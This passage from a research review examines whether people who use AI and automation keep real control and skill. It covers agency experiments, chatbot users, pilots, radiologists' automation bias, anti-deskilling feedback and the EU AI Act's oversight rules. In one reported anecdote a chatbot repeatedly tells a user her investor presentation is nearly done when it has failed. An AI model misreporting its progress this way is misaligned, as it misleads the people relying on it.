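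The players' answers were correct. Their judgment determined which way the ghost went when they used the arrow keys, but not when they used the space bar, which only set it moving. Binding did not reflect this difference at all, so it is a poor guide to the kind of control that matters for decisions.

The missing binding is also less surprising than it may seem, because the gap that players judged ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, and they produced neither. Didion and colleagues also adjusted the errors for the length of each gap, which usually makes the errors average about zero over the whole experiment. If the average error for one gap is then below zero, the average for another has to be above it. They report that the unadjusted errors in their first experiment, which had 35 participants and a plain moving square, followed a similar pattern. The safest reading is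 that binding was weaker for the final outcome than for the computer's immediate response.

Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions can't rely on instinct. They recommend systems that make people stop and think about their part in the outcome. They also admit that moving a ghost is very different from directing surgery, and that the results may not carry over to tasks with serious consequences.

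If they do carry over, the officer who set the criteria in January may not feel that she is doing anything when the loans go out in June. But if somebody asks her who decided that people with an old bankruptcy could borrow, she can think about it and correctly answer that she did.

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four kinds of household robot. Participants expected a fairly strong sense of agency with a robot that acted by itself if they had taught it what to do. They expected much less with a robot that an outside company had programmed or an outside operator was steering. The robots were imaginary and the sample was small, but the answers make sense, because an owner who taught the robot has decided more about what it does.

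### People who say that AI gives them more agency

The main reason to think AI could increase people's control is that it might let them do things they couldn't do before, but experiments with dots and ghosts leave this out. The best evidence for it comes from *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, the researchers studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. Participants kept video diaries, and the researchers interviewed each of them for about two hours in their homes and offices.

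Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, which is broader than felt control over a particular outcome. The experience that people reported most often was that AI had given them more of it. They described five kinds of gain:

- Instrumental gains were in getting things done. One man photographed a broken door, learned from a chatbot what the part was called, and fixed it.
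- Cognitive gains were in thinking clearly and forming opinions.
- Affective gains were in understanding and managing emotions.
- Relational gains were in dealing with other people, for example by working out how an interview might go.
- Structural gains, which were less common, were in finding a way through institutions. A parent in Singapore had not known what to ask about support for an autistic son, and could now test whether the clinicians were any good.

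The parent's case is the strongest of these. A parent who knows what to ask can turn down a poor proposal from the clinicians and look for a better one, rather than having to accept what they propose. More of what happens to the child then depends on the parent's judgment. If the account is accurate, the parent has gained control as well as the feeling of it. The laboratory experiments couldn't have shown this because they gave everybody the same few options from the start.

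People who felt such gains kept using AI even when it failed them. A business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it told her several times that the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, she found that it had failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she thought it had helped her far more than this failure had hurt her. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in some investment advice was not bothered, saying, "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

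Beacock and colleagues argue that these people were weighing what they felt they had gained from the AI against the harm its mistakes might cause, rather than deciding whether to trust it. That is a sensible way to judge a tool if the gains are real, but it would also lead people to keep using a tool whose benefits they had imagined.

Beacock and colleagues themselves warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may consist of confidence and clarity without any new skill or material benefit. They also think AI could increase what people can do now while weakening what they can do later. Several participants had the same worry. One American was delighted with how much AI helped him analyse data, but caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

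The study could not separate real gains from imagined ones, because it relied mainly on what people said about themselves. One woman in Singapore credited AI with her faster promotion and higher pay, but nobody knows how her career would have gone without it. The researchers also recruited only people who used chatbots daily, which excluded anyone who had felt worse off and stopped. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the work, though most participants mainly used ChatGPT, a competitor's product.

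Some of the largest gains came from people with unstable lives. One American woman had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her adviser, her nutritionist and her "big sister", and said it had helped her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. She would probably feel more capable whether she had begun to act on her own judgment or was letting the chatbot judge for her. Users did the latter in the worst conversations that Sharma and colleagues found, where they accepted an AI's judgments about their partners.

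Few participants felt more able to influence society, and a German actor described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to it. People could therefore be right to feel more capable in their own lives while humanity as a whole loses influence over its institutions, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Which way the mismatches run

The experiments in the table changed how much people controlled, or how much they seemed to.

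| Experiment | What changed | Actual control | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | The computer took over more steps | Fell | Fell |
| Coyle and colleagues | The computer pulled the pointer to the chosen target | Fell over the path, unchanged over the target | Fell with medium help (binding) |
| Wen and colleagues | The computer ignored wrong key presses | Fell | Rose when the dot was hard to steer (ratings) |
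| Ueda and colleagues | The computer removed 90% of each error | Fell | No detectable change (ratings) |
| Nakashima and Kumada | The circle flashed at each key press | None, with or without the flash | Rose |
| Didion and colleagues | The person chose the direction, not the computer | Rose | Rose in ratings, but not in binding |

The best-supported mismatch between felt and actual control is that people feel more control than they have. This happens when the computer's contribution is hard to see and the results are good, and people who build AI tools usually aim for good results. Feeling in control is therefore the weakest evidence of actual control when a tool works well and its contribution is hard to notice.

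The evidence that people feel less control than they have is weaker, because it comes mostly from measures of binding. The players who chose the ghost's direction showed no binding for its movement, even though they knew they had caused it.

Felt control is still somewhat useful as a guide to actual control. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making (2019)* compared how much people ought to contribute to a decision when a system helps them, how much they did contribute, and how responsible they felt. People felt more responsible in situations that called for them to contribute more. Their actual contribution accounted for about half of this effect, so their feelings partly reflected what they had done.

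None of these studies compared felt and actual control in professionals who had used an AI tool for years. A bank could make this comparison by randomising the tool's recommendations on borderline loan applications and asking its officers how many of those decisions the tool determined. An officer who answered "about five in 100" when the true figure was 75 would greatly overestimate how much she decides.

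## Does losing skill lead to losing control, and do the same measures protect both?

A bank that made this comparison and found that its officers decide very little would still need to know why. Training could restore both their skill and their control if they follow the tool because they can no longer assess a loan. If they follow it because of how the bank arranges their work, training alone would change little, and the bank would need one remedy for the loss of skill and another for the loss of control.

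### Which skills airline pilots keep

Bainbridge expected people who supervise machines to lose both their skill at handling the controls and their knowledge of the process. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found that airline pilots could still handle the controls well but had trouble keeping track of the flight.

Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director is a display that shows the pilot how to steer. All the same, the sixteen pilots as a group still scanned the instruments and handled the aircraft mostly well.

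None of the pilots practised navigating without the flight computer, and they made more serious mistakes without it. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Nearly all could still work the older radio equipment, but they made mistakes because they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

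The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, and then made the pilot's altimeter give false readings. All 16 pilots said something was wrong. Eleven compared the altimeter with the others in the cockpit, but 12 of 16 still followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

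A pilot supervising an autopilot needs to follow the flight's progress, compare instruments and work out what has failed. The weakest skills were therefore the ones that matter most for supervision, as people who think control depends on skill would fear. Similarly, in Shen and Tamkin's study, the developers who used AI fell furthest behind on debugging.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, with no comparison group, so they could not measure a decline. They describe an older experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained people to fly by instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees still handled the controls surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

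Airline pilots keep flying, however, and watching the automation closely might keep them in practice. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight. But easily distracted pilots might make more errors even if they had lost no skill.

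The experiment did not test whether pilots with weaker skills fail to catch an automated system's mistakes. In the altimeter test, the 12 pilots who went off course trusted the broken instrument and disregarded the flight director, an automated aid, so they were not deferring too much to the automation.

### Experienced radiologists and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether skilled people are better at resisting wrong advice. They had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms (breast X-rays) looked on a standard scale, with suggestions that the researchers said came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

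| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary cases would have missed this benefit. The smaller gap for the most experienced radiologists means their ratings depended less on the suggestion and probably more on their own judgment.

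Experience only partly protected these radiologists. According to Inside Precision Medicine, they averaged more than 15 years of experience, yet they misjudged over half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion.

Medical students, who have some training but little experience, can also do worse because of an AI's mistakes. *AI as Teammate* describes a 2026 experiment by Teng and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations made students' diagnoses less accurate than having no explanation did. The students' confidence also no longer matched whether they were right. *AI as Teammate* also cites studies in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors but no less confident.

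### Why a veteran who loses skill is not a novice

A veteran who lost her skill might not follow wrong advice as often as a beginner does. Dratsch and colleagues compared different people, and radiologists with 15 years' experience differ from beginners in more than skill. They are more senior, they formed their habits before AI tools were common, and some of their less able colleagues may have left the profession. They may also resist advice because they are more confident. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their own ratings.

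Someone who loses skill may keep some of her abilities, as the pilots seem to have done, so she isn't a beginner again. If she also keeps an expert's confidence, she may overrule the tool as often as before, but for worse reasons. She would then still control the decisions but make more bad ones.

A doctor's confidence could also fall faster than her skill. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI systems. Such a doctor might stop overruling the AI while she could still do it well, and so lose control before losing much skill.

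In the theoretical paper *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. But they argue that the delay is still dangerous if someone needs the skill immediately, as a pilot does when a stall warning sounds.

A comparison of auditors comes closer to isolating the effect of lost skill. According to Buijsman and colleagues, among auditors with similar experience, those who had mostly worked with software that supported their audits were less able to do audit tasks. That makes experience a less likely explanation, but auditors who work with such software may differ in other ways. The result is also about how well they did the tasks, not whether they accepted wrong advice.

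### When following wrong advice comes first

Following an AI can also make people worse at the task, so losing control may cause a loss of skill. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023) in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. They made more errors in the direction of its bias than people without AI, and they still made more errors after the researchers took the AI away. They seem to have learned the AI's mistakes. *AI as Teammate* uses the term "mis-skilling" for learning a flawed skill that looks like a real one.

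The experiment included only one task without the AI, straight afterwards, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. But it does show that someone who lets an AI decide can lose something besides practice.

The loan officer with a quota of sixty applications an hour has already lost control, and she could also lose her skill through lack of practice. If the quota lasts for five years, she will have read almost no files. A manager's decision about speed can therefore start the loop from disuse to unchecked approval. More training might slow her loss of skill, but it would not remove the quota that causes it.

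### Measures that protect skill

To protect people's skills, Buijsman and colleagues recommend that those who use AI for high-risk tasks regularly do the same tasks without it, much as doctors and pilots already have to keep their skills up to date. They say it is an open question whether such training would also help people who can't tell when an AI is failing.

The pilots' results give some reason for doubt, because those who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, officers whose bank tested them every spring on the same kinds of bad loan might get better at the test without getting better at noticing anything new.

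Giving hints instead of answers can also help, as it seems to have done in the Turkish school, but it takes away a choice that people may want. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners, and other research in which people got around the restriction. Maier and Schwabe's team tried to protect skill while leaving the answers available.

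In August 2026 they had 704 adults in the United Kingdom practise ten fraction problems and then solve six more alone. One group had no AI. The others had an assistant that offered guidance, and gave the full answer only if they asked for it. Two changes to the assistant produced four groups:

- One group had the assistant with no changes.
- One group got written feedback after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and it suggested something to notice about their own understanding. It didn't tell them how much help to ask for.
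- One group earned fewer points for a right answer if they had asked for more help. They got 10 points if they had asked for guidance at most, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points were worth no money.
- One group had both the feedback and the points.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Unaided test score |
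|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Overall, people who got feedback asked for the full answer on fewer of the problems, by about five percentage points, and scored about five points higher on the test. The points scheme had no detectable effect on either result, although people in that group used the assistant less.

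The evidence for the feedback is promising but thin. Maier and colleagues had predicted the direction of both effects, so they used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. The more common two-sided tests would double these to 0.052 and 0.060, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

There was also little harm to prevent. People with the plain assistant did not score significantly worse than people without AI, perhaps because fewer than 40% of them ever asked for a full answer. Participants took the test straight after the practice, so the result doesn't show how skilled they would be a month later.

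The feedback seems to have worked by weakening the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one full answer, people without feedback asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The feedback did not make people measurably better at predicting their test scores or telling which of their answers were right.

The feedback let people decide how much work to hand over, which a tutor that only gives hints does not. But Maier and colleagues set up the assistant to give correct answers, so the trial can't show whether feedback would help anyone reject a wrong one.

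### Measures that protect control

A bank could protect control by making its officers record a decision before they see the tool's recommendation. Maier and colleagues cite studies in which people evaluated advice more critically when "cognitive forcing functions" made them stop and think before accepting it. But committing to an answer is not enough by itself. The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment had all answered the questions before they talked to the AI, and without feedback they were still easy to mislead.

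Buijsman and colleagues would go further and give the person and the AI separate jobs. They think problems arise when people have to correct an AI that is doing the same task, because its failures are rare and hard to see. They cite a study in which consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when an AI wrote the first draft of their report.

Buijsman and colleagues' best example of separate jobs is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, in which one radiologist and an AI read each mammogram independently, in place of two radiologists. By their account, a patient went for further tests if either saw signs of cancer, and the change improved detection and saved a lot of work. This arrangement protects the radiologist's skill better than her control. She stays in practice because she reads every image herself. She can refer a patient whom the AI would have missed, but under that rule she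 can't stop a referral that the AI has made.

Buijsman and colleagues also propose warning people when the AI is likely to be wrong. A lending screen could show loan officers a warning when an application is very unlike the ones the tool learned from, or point out a fact that the tool ignores. For example, NarxCare, an AI system that predicts whether patients who ask for opioids might be addicted, can count painkillers bought for a pet. A note that the prescription came from a vet would give the doctor a reason to disagree. They expect such warnings to help but acknowledge that the evidence is still lacking.

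Dratsch proposes showing users how probable each of the AI's outputs is, according to Medical Xpress (2023). This would help only if the probabilities were reliable, and Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems can be badly wrong while reporting high confidence. Buijsman and colleagues are also sceptical of explanations, because in experiments with popular explanation techniques, users who saw explanations were no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

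Even a perfect warning can only prompt someone to check. In the altimeter test, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but most still followed the broken instrument. An alarm would have added little to what they already knew. Warnings are therefore likely to help most when the person can work out what to do next, which takes skill.

It is unclear how much extra time helps people reject wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a time limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often, but money and feedback made them follow it less often. A loan officer with twenty minutes per file might therefore still follow the tool's wrong advice if she never learned which loans had failed.

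She also needs to be able to refuse without suffering for it. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises are labelled overprescribers, and may lose their licence or face prosecution. They are formally allowed to disagree with the system, but doing so could end their careers, and more medical training would not change that.

Dratsch also suggests making users feel accountable for their decisions. This could backfire if people have to answer only for the times they overruled the AI, as the doctors do. To avoid this, a bank would have to ask its officers about bad loans they approved on the tool's advice as well as those they approved against it.

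### Restoring one and not the other

Training would not give the officer with the quota more control, because she would still have only one minute per application. Likewise, a person who is given control may still lack the skill to use it.

Suppose the bank drops the quota for the officer who has lost both skill and control, gives her twenty minutes per file and promises not to penalise her for disagreeing with the tool. She has to enter her own decision before she sees the score, and her decision is final. Her judgment determines the loans again, so by the definition used here she has control. But she now gets only 68 out of 100 right, compared with 90 when she used the score. The bank will make worse loans and is unlikely to let her keep deciding for long.

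Margondai and colleagues describe a similar problem. They distinguish a person's role as an active decision-maker, which she can regain within a session, from her underlying competence, which she can rebuild only through sustained practice. They warn that a design that restores only the role may give people "the experience of agency without its substance". The loan officer faces a slightly different danger, because she has real control but can't use it well.

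A bank officer who writes her own assessment of each file before seeing the AI's might eventually regain both skill and control, because writing the assessments is also practice. If the bank saved time by having her do this for only one file in ten, she would still practise regularly but would control only that tenth of the decisions.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, treats competence and authority as separate requirements. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" AI systems, and Article 14 concerns how developers design them. According to the commentary site Agent Liability EU, the people who oversee a system must be able to override an output, interrupt a process or halt the system. In the site's view, oversight would not be effective if halting the system required going through three levels of management.

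*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An officer who can't recognise a bad result might lack the competence, and a doctor who risks her licence by disagreeing might lack the authority.

The officer with the quota is harder to classify. Article 26 doesn't mention time, though "support" could include it. The article also lets organisations decide how to use their own resources, and it doesn't require anyone to test what people can do without the tool. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that's enough. A chart can show who has formal authority, but not whether they have the skill or time to use it.

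These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed both articles without changing them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, which National Law Review says include AI for credit assessment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

A bank that already uses a scoring tool may have much longer to comply, because the duties apply to a system on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The same amendments softened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to support staff in developing that knowledge.

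### An experiment on cause and effect

To find out whether losing skill leads to losing control, researchers would have to change people's skill and then see whether their control changed. They could do this with trainee loan officers and old applications whose outcomes are known, so nobody's loan would be at stake.

The trainees would practise with an AI for several weeks. Researchers would randomly assign each trainee to get either answers or hints from it. Everyone would then take a test to measure their skill without AI.

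Next, the trainees would judge a new set of applications with advice that was sometimes wrong. A random half of each group would see the advice with the application. The other half would have to commit to a decision before seeing the advice, and could then change it. Some applications would come with no advice.

Because less skilled people make more mistakes even without advice, the best measure is the share of people's right judgments that wrong advice overturns:

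share overturned = (accuracy without advice − accuracy with wrong advice) / accuracy without advice

For example, if trainees got 75% right without advice and 30% right with wrong advice, the advice would have overturned 45/75, or 60%, of their right judgments.

The numbers in the table are invented. The last three columns give the share overturned that each view might predict.

| Practice and timing of advice | Unaided test score | If people can lose skill and keep control | If control depends on skill | If control depends on a person's position |
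|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, advice shown at once | 60% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Answers, advice after committing | 60% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Hints, advice shown at once | 75% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Hints, advice after committing | 75% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If control depends on skill, practising with answers instead of hints should raise the share overturned, here by 30 points, and timing should matter less. If control depends on a person's position, timing should matter a lot, here by 40 points, and the type of practice should hardly matter. People who think that skill can be lost without losing control would also expect the type of practice to make little difference. This is compatible with position mattering most, so the experiment could support both views.

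A large effect of practice would not quite prove that skill was the cause, because trainees who had spent weeks receiving answers might also have got into the habit of accepting them. To check, the researchers could add questions on a subject that nobody had practised. If the trainees who had received answers followed more wrong advice on those questions too, habit would explain at least part of the effect.

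The experiment could also test the opposite direction. If the trainees kept working under the same arrangement for six months and then took another test without AI, the researchers could see whether those who committed first had kept more of their skill. To study deskilling rather than a failure to learn, they would need to repeat the experiment with experienced officers, probably over a year or more.

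The practice would have to create a large difference in skill. In the invented figures, if control depends on skill, a 15-point difference in test scores changes the share overturned by 30 points. The feedback in the fractions trial changed test scores by only about five points. At the same rate, a five-point difference would change the share overturned by about ten points, which a small experiment could easily miss.
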